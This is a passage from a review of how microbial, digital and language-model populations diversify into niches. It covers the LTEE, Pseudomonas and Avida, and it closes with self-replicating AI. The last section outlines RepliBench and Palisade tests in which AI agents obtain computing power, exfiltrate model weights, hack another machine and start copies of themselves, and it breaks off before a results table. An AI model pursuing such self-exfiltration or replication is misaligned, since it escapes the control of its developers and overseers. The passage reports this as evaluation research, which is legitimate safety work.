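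Cells that could not use citrate survived after citrate users took over the population. They started growing sooner after each transfer than the users did, and grew faster on glucose. When Blount mixed users and non-users from generation 33,000 in different proportions, every mixture moved towards about 1 per cent non-users, as negative frequency dependence predicts.

The non-users then adapted to feed on the succinate and related molecules that citrate users release, as Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. The innovation therefore created a second niche, in addition to the one based on citrate.

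The non-users persisted for some 12,000 generations after citrate use appeared, then vanished between generations 43,500 and 44,000. To test whether the citrate users had finally out-evolved them, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, restarted 20 populations from generation 43,500 and 20 from generation 40,000. If a superior type of citrate user had already been spreading at generation 43,500, the non-users should have died out again in most of the populations restarted from that point. After 500 generations, they were still present in all 40 populations. With no extinctions in the 20 runs from generation 43,500, an extinction risk above about 14 per cent per run is unlikely.

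Turner and colleagues also reintroduced a non-user from generation 43,000 to citrate users from after the non-users' extinction. It usually grew from about 3,000 cells per millilitre to several million within a week. Chance loss during transfers cannot explain the extinction either, because the flask had held more than ten million non-users and about 100,000 would have reached the next flask each time. The researchers concluded that a rare accident, such as soap left in a flask, had probably killed them.

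The accident created another ecological opportunity by leaving the non-users' niche empty. By generation 50,000, the reintroduced non-user could still invade the population, but it reached only about a tenth of its usual density, evidently because some citrate users had begun to move into that niche. Turner and colleagues continued one of their restarted populations, which they named Ara−7, to see how the citrate users would evolve if the non-users remained.

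### One population in twelve

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other LTEE population has evolved citrate use in the two decades since. Together, the twelve populations have evolved it once in over 900,000 generations. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three of the other populations had come to need citrate to grow best on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron.

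Minnich and Hovde question whether the rarity of citrate use shows that it depended on a particular history. Their group and others have obtained strong citrate users within weeks by starving *E. coli* in the presence of citrate. Leon and colleagues reply that those experiments differ from the LTEE. Under prolonged starvation, even a weak ability to use citrate is a great advantage, and rivals that grow better on glucose cannot outcompete the citrate users. In the LTEE, cells go without glucose for only 16 to 18 hours a day.

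This accounts for much of the difference in speed, but the strain's history seems to matter as well as the severity of selection. In the 2008 replays, 840 cultures of the ancestor and early clones produced no citrate users in 45 to 59 days on plates where citrate was the main food.

Adaptation has slowed in the other eleven populations too, so large improvements on glucose should no longer prevent weak citrate users from spreading. At generation 50,000, none of the eleven had lost *citT* or *dctA*. Leon and colleagues suspect that some may be in the state that Ara−3 passed through between generations 10,000 and 20,000, when the first step was harmful. One of their main candidates for the cause of that harm is mutations in *nadR*, a gene that affects central metabolism, and all twelve populations have them.

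## What decides whether a population diversifies

All twelve LTEE flasks contained citrate, but only one population evolved to live on it. A vacant niche is therefore not enough to make a population diversify. The best evidence about what else matters comes from experiments where researchers changed one condition, such as which types were already present, and checked whether new types appeared.

### Occupied niches

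Brockhurst and colleagues tested whether *Pseudomonas fluorescens* still diversifies in an unshaken tube when specialists already live there. They collected six smooth, six wrinkly and six fuzzy types from earlier radiations and combined them into 63 different resident communities. They added the smooth ancestor to each community at one cell per hundred residents, and put the ancestor alone in six more tubes. After three days, they spread samples on plates where only the ancestor's descendants could grow.

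The more niches the residents occupied, the fewer new types the ancestor produced. Wrinkly residents had by far the largest effect:

| Residents in the tube | Tubes with new wrinkly types | Tubes with new fuzzy types |
|---|---|---|
| Some wrinkly | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| No wrinkly | 30 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| Some fuzzy | 14 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| No fuzzy | 16 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

A single resident wrinkly type blocked new wrinkly types as effectively as several did. This surprised the researchers, because different wrinkly types can share the surface. Adding one wrinkly type at the start made the final community less diverse, with an average of 2.3 types compared with 5.3 in tubes that started without residents.

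Residents might prevent mutants from arising or only prevent them from spreading. To distinguish these possibilities, Fukami, Beaumont and colleagues (2007), in *Immigration history controls diversification in experimental adaptive radiation*, added a wrinkly type to unshaken tubes at different times. The smooth ancestor diversified about as much as it did alone when the wrinkly type arrived a day or more after it, but hardly diversified when the wrinkly type arrived first or only six hours after it.

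Mutants still arose in those tubes. The team repeated the experiment with an ancestor engineered so that any mutation to the wrinkly form also switched on resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. Treating samples with kanamycin revealed new wrinkly mutants in every tube that had appeared to have none, at frequencies between one in ten thousand and one in a million. Nine out of ten of these mutants could invade a population of the ancestor, so the wrinkly resident must have kept them from spreading.

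The resident did not need to be better adapted than the mutants. Four wrinkly types did equally well when they started in equal numbers, but any of them dominated the surface if it started a thousand times as common as the others.

This advantage faded over the 40 days that Fukami and colleagues kept the cultures going. From day 30, the order of arrival no longer had a significant effect on the number of types, because the more diverse communities had gradually lost types rather than because the less diverse ones had caught up.

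A different species can also block diversification. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* describes an experiment in which researchers grew each species alone in five still tubes and both together in five more. Once a week for eight weeks, they mixed each culture and moved a thousandth of it to fresh broth. All five *E. coli* cultures grown alone evolved a small-colony type, which made up 27 per cent of the cells on average. The researchers found no small colonies in the two-species cultures, but each plate would have held only about 50 *E. coli* colonies, so they could have missed a type that made up less than 1 per cent.

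The small-colony type may live on food left over in week-old broth. If so, *P. fluorescens* may have eaten that food first, but the researchers did not identify the niche.

*E. coli* did not have the same effect on *P. fluorescens*, which split into smooth and wrinkly types in all five mixed cultures, even though its population was only about a seventh as large as when it grew alone. *E. coli* may instead have influenced which mutations spread. Eight of ten *P. fluorescens* clones from mixed cultures had mutations in the same gene, compared with three of eight from pure cultures. Two of these mutants increased relative to their ancestor when *E. coli* was present, but the researchers did not repeat the test without *E. coli*, so they did not show that the benefit depended on it.

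### A resident strain in the mouse gut

A resident gut strain can change how a newcomer evolves even if it does not keep the newcomer out. In *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut*, Frazão, Konrad and colleagues (2022) gave nine mice an antibiotic for a day and then introduced a marked laboratory strain of *E. coli*. This invader settled in seven mice. Three of them also carried a native *E. coli* strain, while the other four had no close relative to compete with the invader. The team sequenced samples of the invader over time and estimated that it went through about 15 generations a day.

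The clearest case of lasting diversification came from a mouse without the native strain. No mutation spread to the whole invader population in about 6,540 generations, although one reached 85 per cent within two months. Two other such mice showed weaker signs of coexisting ecotypes, and in one a mutation took over after 6,000 generations. Data from the fourth such mouse covered too short a period to classify it.

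Sweeps were significantly more frequent in the three mice with the native strain. The researchers counted 22 sweeps in just over 7,000 generations in one mouse, and seven in fewer than 3,000 in another.

One likely reason involves galactonate, a sugar acid that both strains can eat. Mutations in *dgoR*, a gene that affects galactonate use, helped the invader when they were rare but harmed it when they were common, so invaders with and without the mutations could coexist. These mutations appeared only in mice without the native strain. To test this link, the team put equal numbers of a *dgoR* mutant and its ancestor into six new mice, three of which had received the native strain. The mutant fell to about 10 per cent of the invader population in mice without the native strain, and to a very low level in mice with it.

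The researchers chose which mice had the native strain only in this short test, so the two groups of mice in the long experiment may have differed in other ways. The native strain also carried viruses that inserted themselves into the invader's genome. These viruses brought metabolic benefits but sometimes killed the cell, and over a few thousand generations the invader evolved to keep them dormant more often. Some sweeps may therefore have come from adaptation to the viruses rather than from having fewer niches.

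The team also let evolved invaders from four of the mice compete against their ancestor in new mice. Only the two populations that had evolved mainly by sweeps outcompeted the ancestor. The two diversified populations seemed to have adapted more narrowly to their original hosts. This is one of the few comparisons of fitness between diversified and undiversified populations, and it gives no sign that diversification sped up adaptation in general, though it might have missed fitness gains specific to the original mouse.

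A later experiment gives a reason to be cautious about inferring ecotypes from lasting genetic variety. Frazão, Seixas and colleagues (2025), in *Clonal interference and genomic repair during strain coexistence in the gut*, introduced both strains into nine mice at the same time. The strains coexisted in eight of the mice for the three months of the experiment, or about 1,600 generations. The native strain had more than ten times as many cells as the laboratory strain but no complete sweeps, while the laboratory strain had nine.

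The researchers attribute the native strain's variety to clonal interference. In six of the eight mice, they found several mutations competing within the same gene. But in their simulations, clonal interference could explain the results only if all beneficial mutations gave similar advantages of about 1 per cent, so ecotypes remain a possible explanation. The case for ecotypes is stronger in the 2022 experiment, because the variety lasted four times as long and the team had shown that *dgoR* mutants did better when rare.

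### Removing one ecotype

If residents prevent diversification, removing one might allow it to start again. Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, tested this with S, the acetate specialist that coexists with the faster-growing L in the LTEE population Ara−2. They grew 12 cultures of a single S clone from generation 6,500 in the LTEE medium without L. After nine days, or about 60 generations, two cultures produced large colonies. The descendants of these colonies also formed large colonies, so the change was heritable. The team named the new type S-big, or SB.

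All the SB clones tested did better against S when they were rare, and many appeared able to coexist with it. But when the researchers added a little SB to a stable mixture of S and L, SB could not invade. This would explain why SB had never become established in Ara−2, where L was always present.

Removing a type can make room for a replacement that lives differently. Unlike L, which it replaced, SB grew only about as fast as S at generation 6,500 but did better once the glucose had run out. In the pairs from generation 40,000, however, SB did better during growth and S did better afterwards.

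The team also tried S clones from generations 17,000 and 40,000, with 24 cultures of each, and none produced visible SB colonies in 60 generations. If the two successes had been randomly distributed among all 60 cultures, both would have been among the 12 early ones only about 4 per cent of the time. The later clones probably diversify less readily, but two successes are too few to be sure.

In rich broth, SB appeared within one to three days in nearly all cultures from all three generations. The S lineage had therefore kept the ability to produce this type for more than 30,000 generations. But SB grows better than S in rich broth, so the result does not show that the later clones would have diversified in the LTEE medium with more time.

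L did not visibly diversify when the team grew it alone, though they could have missed a new type whose colonies looked ordinary. The team found no mutation that consistently distinguished SB from S. Many different mutations may produce SB, or the cause may be a heritable change outside the DNA sequence. If mutations are the cause, Ara−2's high mutation rate, about a hundred times the ancestor's, may have made diversification unusually fast.

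### How earlier adaptation limits later options

A population that has adapted to one niche may have trouble producing successful specialists for another. In *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations* (2003), Buckling, Wills and Colegrave let *P. fluorescens* evolve in laboratory tubes and isolated the most common types to test how well they could diversify. As fitness rose over time, the ability to diversify fell sharply.

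Further experiments ruled out the explanations that the evolved types had become generalists able to fill several niches at once or had lost their general capacity to evolve. Buckling and colleagues concluded that specialization itself can reduce the potential to diversify. A population whose adaptation has slowed has often become well adapted to one niche, so it may be poorly placed to enter the new niche that could help it.

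A single useful mutation can close off a niche. *E. coli* can form a film on the surface of broth in a tube, where oxygen is plentiful, if it makes enough of the hair-like fibres called fimbriae. *Multi-omic Characterization of Intraspecies Variation in Laboratory and Natural Environments* describes earlier populations in such tubes that split into surface and liquid ecotypes, which coexisted for more than 10,000 generations.

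Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, deleted *fimA*, a gene needed to make these fibres. The deletion saved energy, and the altered strain initially outcompeted the normal one. The researchers then evolved both strains for 91 days, or about 215 generations, with six populations of each in tubes and six of each in flasks. In the flasks, shaking mixes the broth more evenly and a surface film brings little benefit.

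Normal populations in tubes formed more film by day 7. The altered populations never formed any, although *E. coli* has 11 other sets of fimbriae genes that it normally keeps switched off. At the end, the altered populations in tubes averaged a fitness of 1.04 relative to their own ancestor, while the other three groups averaged 1.29 to 1.40.

The experiment shows that losing access to a niche can hold a population back. It is weaker evidence that access to a niche speeds up adaptation, because the normal strain started with lower fitness and part of its gain was catching up. Against the altered ancestor, the evolved normal populations from tubes were only just significantly fitter. Both strains also made large gains in flasks, where there was little reason to colonize the surface. The experiment did not test whether a newly opened niche would speed up adaptation in a population where it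 had already slowed.

### Food, disturbance and spatial structure

The physical environment affects whether the benefits of specializing make up for its disadvantages. In *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004) varied the food supply and the rate of disturbance in cultures of *P. fluorescens*. Diversity was highest at intermediate levels of each and declined towards the extremes.

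Kassen and colleagues attribute the decline to the fitness lost by specializing, which varies with food supply and disturbance. Selection can favour different specialists even where they cannot coexist. For example, frequent disturbance might break up a surface mat before its members gain enough oxygen to offset the fitness they lost by building it. More food or less disturbance therefore does not always produce more types.

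Spatial structure can encourage specialization outside laboratory broth too. In *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*, van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020) evolved *P. fluorescens* for 48 days in sterile potting compost. Six populations lived in intact compost, and six lived in compost mixed with water and shaken, which evened out differences between spots.

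The team then took ten clones from each population and measured their growth on a wide range of foods. Clones from intact compost differed more in which foods they grew best on, a sign of specialization, but total variation in growth did not differ significantly between the two treatments.

The two treatments also differed in temperature and the amount of compost, and the populations in intact compost ended up nearly three times as large. Larger populations produce more mutants, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result agrees with the contrast between still and shaken tubes, even though the compost populations may have gone through as few as 12 generations.

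### Niches that one type creates for another

Residents can create opportunities as well as block them. Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, studied populations that had evolved for about 1,200 generations in a medium containing both glucose and acetate. Marx (2013), in the commentary *Can You Sequence Ecology?*, reports that all ten populations in the original experiment split into two types. These types resemble L and S, with "slow switchers" that grow faster on glucose and "fast switchers" that start on acetate sooner.

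Herron and Doebeli sequenced samples from 16 points in the history of three of these populations, along with two clones of each type from every population. Mutations spread in a similar order:

1. Mutations associated with slow switchers rose first, reaching more than 65 per cent of each population by generation 342. Slow switchers would have left more acetate available later in the day.
2. Mutations associated with fast switchers then became common. Many affected genes involved in using acetate or taking up glucose.
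3. After generation 500, at least five different mutations in the gene *nadR* appeared in each population. All the sequenced slow switchers had a *nadR* mutation, and none of the fast switchers did.
4. In two populations, another set of mutations then spread among the fast switchers.

Herron and Doebeli suggest that slow switchers and fast switchers each created an opportunity for the other as they evolved. Marx cites other experiments that support one direction of this, in which fast switchers were more likely to emerge if slow switchers had already evolved. Researchers had also shown that the two types coexist because each does better when rare. No mutation spread through an entire population in 1,200 generations, although some spread through one of the two types.

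The later exchanges are less certain. Marx points out that *nadR* mutations may have become useful because of earlier mutations in the slow switchers, whether or not fast switchers were present. Marx suggests testing this by mixing strains with and without the relevant mutations. *nadR* also mutated in all twelve LTEE populations, which received no acetate from the experimenters, so these mutations are not a specific response to fast switchers. The sequences also do not show whether fitness rose faster after each exchange.

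### Where the experiments disagree

Brockhurst and colleagues found that residents suppress diversification, but *Interspecific Niche Competition Increases Morphological Diversity in Multi-Species Microbial Communities* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that they can promote it. Chu and colleagues grew *P. fluorescens* with different combinations of four other bacterial species. *P. fluorescens* became more diverse when its competitors were more diverse.

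They attribute this to particular competitors that occupied the same niche as the *P. fluorescens* type that would otherwise have dominated, and so prevented it from excluding the others. In the experiment by Brockhurst and colleagues, wrinkly residents competed directly with the new wrinkly types. The two results are therefore compatible, but the number of competitors doesn't reliably predict whether a population will diversify. It matters more whether the competitors hold back the new types or the new types' strongest rivals.

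Earlier adaptation made *P. fluorescens* less able to diversify, but in the glucose-acetate cultures, the evolution of slow switchers made fast switchers more likely to appear. Adaptation can commit cells to one niche while changing their surroundings in ways that enlarge another. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the trade-offs and by-products involved, so a slowdown in adaptation alone does not predict whether a population will split.

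Despite these differences, new types repeatedly face the same obstacle of having to increase from a few cells while other types are already common. Wrinkly mutants arose beside wrinkly residents but stayed rare, and SB could not invade a mixture of S and L. In other cases, the necessary mutation seems never to have arisen. For example, the *E. coli* without *fimA* never switched on its other fimbriae.

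A population may fail to diversify because residents are suppressing suitable mutants or because no suitable mutant exists. Searching for rare mutants, as Fukami and colleagues did with kanamycin, can distinguish the two cases. If residents are suppressing mutants, the population may diversify within days of losing those residents, whereas if no suitable mutant exists, an empty niche may stay empty for thousands of generations.

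## Digital organisms and self-replicating language models

When bacteria fail to enter a niche, researchers often cannot tell which mutations the bacteria would have needed or how often those mutations arose. With computer programs that copy themselves, researchers can record every mutation, add or remove a resource, and switch mutation off. Researchers have used such programs to study diversification since the early 2000s, and in 2026 one researcher made language models that also copy themselves.

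### Programs that compete for rewards

Most of this work uses Avida, the system in which Wiser found the same slowing rise in fitness as in the LTEE. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) explains how Avida works. Each organism is a list of simple computer instructions, which a virtual processor carries out in order. An experiment usually begins with a program that can only copy itself, one instruction at a time, to produce an offspring. Occasionally a copied instruction changes at random, and later generations inherit the change. Each offspring overwrites another program, so programs that copy themselves quickly tend to leave more descendants.

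Programs can gain extra processing time by performing logic functions, such as comparing two numbers digit by digit. The researcher decides which functions are rewarded, and each rewarded function acts as a food. In the simplest set-up, a function gives the same reward however many programs perform it. Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria (2002), in *Evolution of stable ecosystems in populations of digital organisms*, limited the supply of rewards, so each program got less from a function as more programs performed it. This gave rare types an advantage, and stable communities of several types evolved.

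Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, tested how the number of types depends on the resource supply. They used populations of 3,000 programs and nine functions, each with its own resource. The ancestor could perform none of the functions. They varied the supply rate over six orders of magnitude across the experiments.

No lasting split occurred at the lowest and highest rates of resource supply. When resources were very scarce, performing a function took a program more time than it gained. When they were very abundant, the pools hardly ran down, so rare types had no advantage and the fastest copier took over. At intermediate rates, one ancestral type gave rise to as many as six. When the team switched off mutation and reintroduced types from a six-type community at low numbers, those types increased and the community returned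 to balance.

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* lost its diversity when shaking removed the separate regions of its tube, but a mixture of limited resources was enough to make the digital organisms diversify without separate regions. They had none because each newborn program replaced one chosen at random. In the six-type community, each type used more of at least one resource than any other type did, but only one type specialized in a single resource.

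The types also kept evolving after they split. Chow and colleagues found a fairly constant rate of genetic change along each branch, but their count included harmless mutations, so it does not measure gains in fitness. Sometimes a new type drove out two established ones at once, much as general improvements eliminate ecotypes in the model by Good, Martis and Hallatschek. The number of types often recovered afterwards.

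This turnover continues for a long time. Olson (2013), in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, describes digital ecosystems that evolved for about 60,000 generations and then for about 60,000 more. The resources and the number of types stayed the same, but the types themselves changed. Digital organisms can also create niches for one another. In *Evolution of Resource Competition between Mutually Dependent Digital Organisms*, organisms that used either of two resources produced the other as waste, and two types evolved, each living on the other's waste.

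### The same programs with and without niches

*The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012) directly compared populations with and without niches. The target function was EQU, which marks every position where two binary numbers agree. It is the hardest of the nine functions and takes at least 19 coordinated instructions.

A program that performed a function had its speed multiplied by

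2^(V × A),

where V is a value from 1 for the easiest functions to 5 for EQU, and A is the amount of resource the program obtained. Without niches, A was always 1. With niches, A was 0.25 per cent of whatever remained in that function's pool, up to a maximum of 1. If many programs performed an easy function and left 100 units in its pool, the function raised a program's speed by only 19 per cent. The first program to perform EQU would find a full pool and run 32 times as fast.

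Walker found that after about 27,500 generations, EQU had evolved in 167 of 200 populations with niches, compared with 67 of 200 without them.

Populations with niches produced the mutations needed for EQU more often. Walker ran further populations in which the software detected any mutation that produced EQU, recorded it and replaced it with another random mutation. These mutations arose 28.6 times per thousand units of Avida time with niches and 3.6 times without. The underlying mutation rate was the same, so the populations with niches must have contained more programs that were a single mutation away from EQU.

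Greater diversity alone does not explain this. When Walker cut the resource supply to a tenth, the populations became more diverse, but mutations to EQU arose only 2.9 times per thousand units. The typical program in these populations performed two functions, compared with six at the higher supply. EQU evolves from parts of simpler functions, and these specialists had too few of those parts.

Another reason was that niches made it cheaper to give up old functions. A mutation that produces EQU often breaks something else. Of the 167 mutations that first produced EQU in the populations with niches, 50 would have been neutral or harmful without niches. Where many programs shared the old functions, those functions paid little, so losing them hardly mattered. Walker tested this by changing the rewards in populations without niches, so that giving up easier functions for harder ones always paid:

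| Rewards | Populations that evolved EQU, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No niches, ordinary rewards | 67 |
| No niches, EQU worth more than all other functions together | 100 |
| No niches, every harder function worth more than all easier ones together | 136 |
| Niches, ordinary rewards | 167 |

Cheaper trade-offs therefore account for much of the benefit of niches, but not all of it.

This is good evidence that niches can help a population evolve a difficult trait. It doesn't test whether niches can restart adaptation once it has slowed, because the niches were there from the beginning and Walker counted the populations that evolved EQU instead of tracking how fast fitness rose. To test that, someone would have to let populations adapt with unlimited rewards until they stalled, then make the rewards depletable in half of them.

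### Algorithms that keep niches on purpose

Engineers solve practical problems with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of the better ones and discard the worse. Goings (2010), in *Natural Niching*, explains that these algorithms tend to converge quickly on a local peak, a solution that is better than its close variants but not the best available. They then stagnate because nearly every member of the population is on that peak.

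One remedy for convergence is crowding, which dates from 1975. Each new solution replaces the most similar member of a small sample of the population, so it competes mainly with its own kind. If the sample contains nothing similar, the new solution replaces one of a different kind by mistake. The population still converges eventually. A later version makes offspring compete with their most similar parent, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Another approach divides the population into "islands" that exchange few members.

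Niching methods maintain several kinds of solution indefinitely. Goings developed one called Eco-EA, which, like the Avida experiments, attaches a limited resource to each trait the engineer wants to evolve. On several problems, including designing software for a sensor network, Eco-EA found complex functions significantly faster than ordinary evolutionary algorithms. Its solutions also adapted more readily to new environments.

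The POET algorithm, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, created new niches as it ran. It paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses, generated new courses from old ones, and regularly checked whether a walker from one course could outperform the current walker on another. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a kneeling gait. A copy transferred to a course with stumps learned to stand up. After the algorithm returned it to flat ground, the upright walker went on to outperform the kneeling one. A walker that trained for longer on flat ground alone never stood up.

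This example comes closer to a restart than anything in Avida. A stalled lineage moved to a new niche, then was tested back in the old environment and compared with a lineage that had never left. But it is a single case, and the walkers did not copy or move themselves. The algorithm also tried many transfers and kept the ones that worked, so the example does not show how often a random move would help.

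More recent systems use language models to write the variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves computer programs, dividing its population into islands and keeping good programs of different kinds. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) evolves the code of AI agents and keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can return to a branch that once looked unpromising. In both systems, the language model supplies the mutations but does not reproduce.

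*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolving population of language-model agents. The agents share one fixed model and differ only in their prompts, which set out when each agent should act and what it should do. At each step, the eligible agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent earns money by leaving a task in a state that others can use. Agents also pay regular rent. Rich agents produce altered copies, and revised versions replace bankrupt agents.

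The population's score on questions about company finances rose from 45 to 60 per cent over 30 training tasks, though each agent could use only one of four tools. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with access to all four. It multiplied briefly, but soon only one generalist was left, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions for many situations, whereas the specialists' prompts gave more precise rules for a few.

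The specialists' persistence resembles the coexistence of ecotypes. However, Qi and colleagues did not run a version without niches, so the score may have risen for other reasons. When they stopped replacing failed agents with revised ones, the average score fell from 52.5 to 26 per cent. This shows that the population needed new variants, but not that it needed separate niches.

### Language models with a genome

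In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) treated the language model as the organism. The simplest way for it to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every copy is then identical, so selection has no differences to act on and the lineage cannot evolve. This applies only to inheritance through the weights. The agents of Qi and colleagues evolved through changes to their prompts while their weights stayed fixed.

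In a second mode, the model passes on a genome, a string of text that it has learned to write out when prompted. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls "the box", runs this string as a program. The program creates a new model with random weights and trains it to reproduce the string. When the new model writes out the string, any mistakes become mutations. The box runs the programs without checking their content, but it blocks access to the network and to other organisms' files.

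The first ancestor had about 1.2 million weights and a genome of 1,791 characters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any change to the code breaks it. When Hintze added text that the program ignores, some mutations became harmless and later generations inherited them.

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze built a deliberately poor replicator with 48 extra lines that together determined the model's size, learning rate and length of training. Mutations in these lines could change the model slightly without breaking it. Each of 100 organisms was allowed 40 trillion calculations per generation. Its own training counted toward this limit, and each offspring took another trillion. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring.

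Two mutations raised the share of exact copies among offspring from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the extra lines. One made the model slightly larger, and the other raised its learning rate. Both swept through the population, which nearly died out between the two sweeps, when only 7 to 12 of 100 organisms were viable.

The average number of exact copies per organism rose from about 1 to 20. The budget allowed at most 40 offspring, so the average could at most double from there. The easy improvements in copying had largely run out after two mutations.

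An earlier population shows the danger of selecting for the wrong trait. Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained at all supplied 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What selection kept and what drifted

Hintze next followed single lineages, keeping the best of a few offspring at each step. One lineage carried instructions for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent's sensors have a gap, so it must remember what it has seen. A table of 64 letters controlled the agent's moves, and in the ancestor this table was random.

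The genome included code that trained each model to vary those 64 letters while copying everything else accurately. On average, an offspring differed from its parent in about four letters. The lineage improved quickly and then more slowly:

| Step | Trials handled correctly, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| 8 | 64 |
| 41 | 72 |
| 72 | 77 |
| 107 | 80 |

The first eight steps added 26 successes, while the last 35 steps added only three, a pattern of diminishing-returns adaptation that ended at a perfect score. When Hintze had an ordinary program, rather than the language model, mutate the same kind of table, 30 simulated lineages improved at about the same rate.

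Whatever was not under selection deteriorated. A second lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect its success, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them. A third carried a short story, which lost its title and about 40 per cent of its text. Selection in that lineage favoured copying accurately and with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

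Parts of the block-catching lineage's machinery also decayed. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make each copy, which did not matter because selection acted only on the game. At step 97, the code that varied the table became unable to write three of the 12 possible letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score, but a new task that required those letters would probably have been harder for it than for its ancestor. The fuzzy spreaders in *Pseudomonas* similarly had to repair an old mutation before they could form a strong mat.

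### Mutating the weights

In a third mode, the weights are the genome. The model writes a program that copies the model's weights to its offspring and changes a few of them at random. This requires no training, but the same weights also determine what program the offspring will write, so a random change can damage that program.

Hintze ran 100 populations on the block-catching game at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor got half the trials right. At every rate, the viable organisms improved only to an average of 57 to 60 per cent before stalling, and no population came near a perfect score.

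At the highest mutation rate, each copy had about one changed weight out of 10,761, and most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve others stopped mutating. In each, nearly every viable organism made the same two-character error in writing the mutation instruction, which turned the rest of the line into a comment that the computer skips. Organisms that copied themselves exactly had no defective offspring, so they took over, and evolution ended. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that test died out.

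These populations stalled while improvements were still possible. The game had a perfect solution, which the lineage with the self-varying table had found in 107 steps. The difference was that the lineage varied its table while protecting its copying code, whereas in the stalled populations each mutation could alter either.

### Teaching a copy

All these models were tiny. Hintze also tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion weights, could reproduce by teaching. Its genome was a program that generated text from the parent and trained a new model on that text. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program, so Hintze first trained it to repeat one.

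After training on two billion tokens (fragments of text), the child copied the genome almost perfectly but kept much less of the parent's knowledge. On seven standard tests, it recovered only about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing. The losses were largest for text unlike what the parent usually writes. A lineage that reproduced this way might therefore lose the unusual knowledge that could help it enter a new niche, although Hintze measured only one generation.

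Making one such child took about two days on a rented high-end chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Training a population of 100 better-trained children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Larger models can write a working replicator, and five of nine leading commercial models did so when prompted, but copying them by teaching would take far more computation.

Hintze did not test a fifth mode, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further on inherited text that varies from one generation to the next. This would preserve most of the parent's abilities and still allow heritable change, so it may be the most plausible way for a capable model's weights to evolve.

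### No move to a new niche

The block-catching lineage shows that a very small model can adapt to a narrow task. Hintze warns that someone could select a similar replicator to exploit a security weakness. But each lineage had the same task throughout, so Hintze did not test whether a stalled lineage would resume adapting if given a new one. Hintze also stopped reporting results for the block-catching lineage once it reached a perfect score.

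Changing the task would not be a good enough test on its own. If the perfect block-catcher suddenly had to catch large blocks and avoid small ones, it would get every trial wrong, whereas a random controller would get about half right. The block-catcher's score would probably then rise quickly, but at first it would only be recovering from an unusually bad start.

A better test would follow POET's example. Researchers could take a lineage that had stalled short of a perfect score, move some copies to a related task, keep the others on the original task, and later compare both groups on the original. The populations that stalled at 57 to 60 per cent would be poor candidates, because their mutations would still damage the copying code whatever the task.

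## Hosting, financial and social niches seen so far

Hintze's language models reproduced inside software that gave them computing power and a task. Outside such software, a self-copying AI system would have to find machines to run on, pay for or steal them, and perhaps get help from people. Researchers and journalists have documented AI systems doing parts of this. Evolution in such a niche would also require copying, inheritance and selection, and no AI system has yet clearly shown all three outside a laboratory.

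### Machines to run on

Criminals have run unauthorised software on other people's computers for years. In cryptojacking, they install programs that mine cryptocurrency, and the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. They also break into cloud accounts, which let customers rent computers over the internet, and run up bills in the owners' names. Since about 2024, some have used stolen accounts to run language models and sell access to them. The hosting niche therefore exists, but people write the software and collect the money. Some mining programs copy themselves from machine to machine, but programmers write the improved versions.

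The usual baseline for what AI systems can do without such help is RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025. It covers obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, starting the model on new computers and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main result, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 groups when given ten tries per task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the tested models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at the rest.

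RepliBench scored each part separately, so a model could pass most of the tests and still be unable to make a working copy of itself. If copying took five independent steps and a model completed each one 70 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in about 17 per cent of attempts.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into another computer, transfer a model's weights, supporting software and instructions, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

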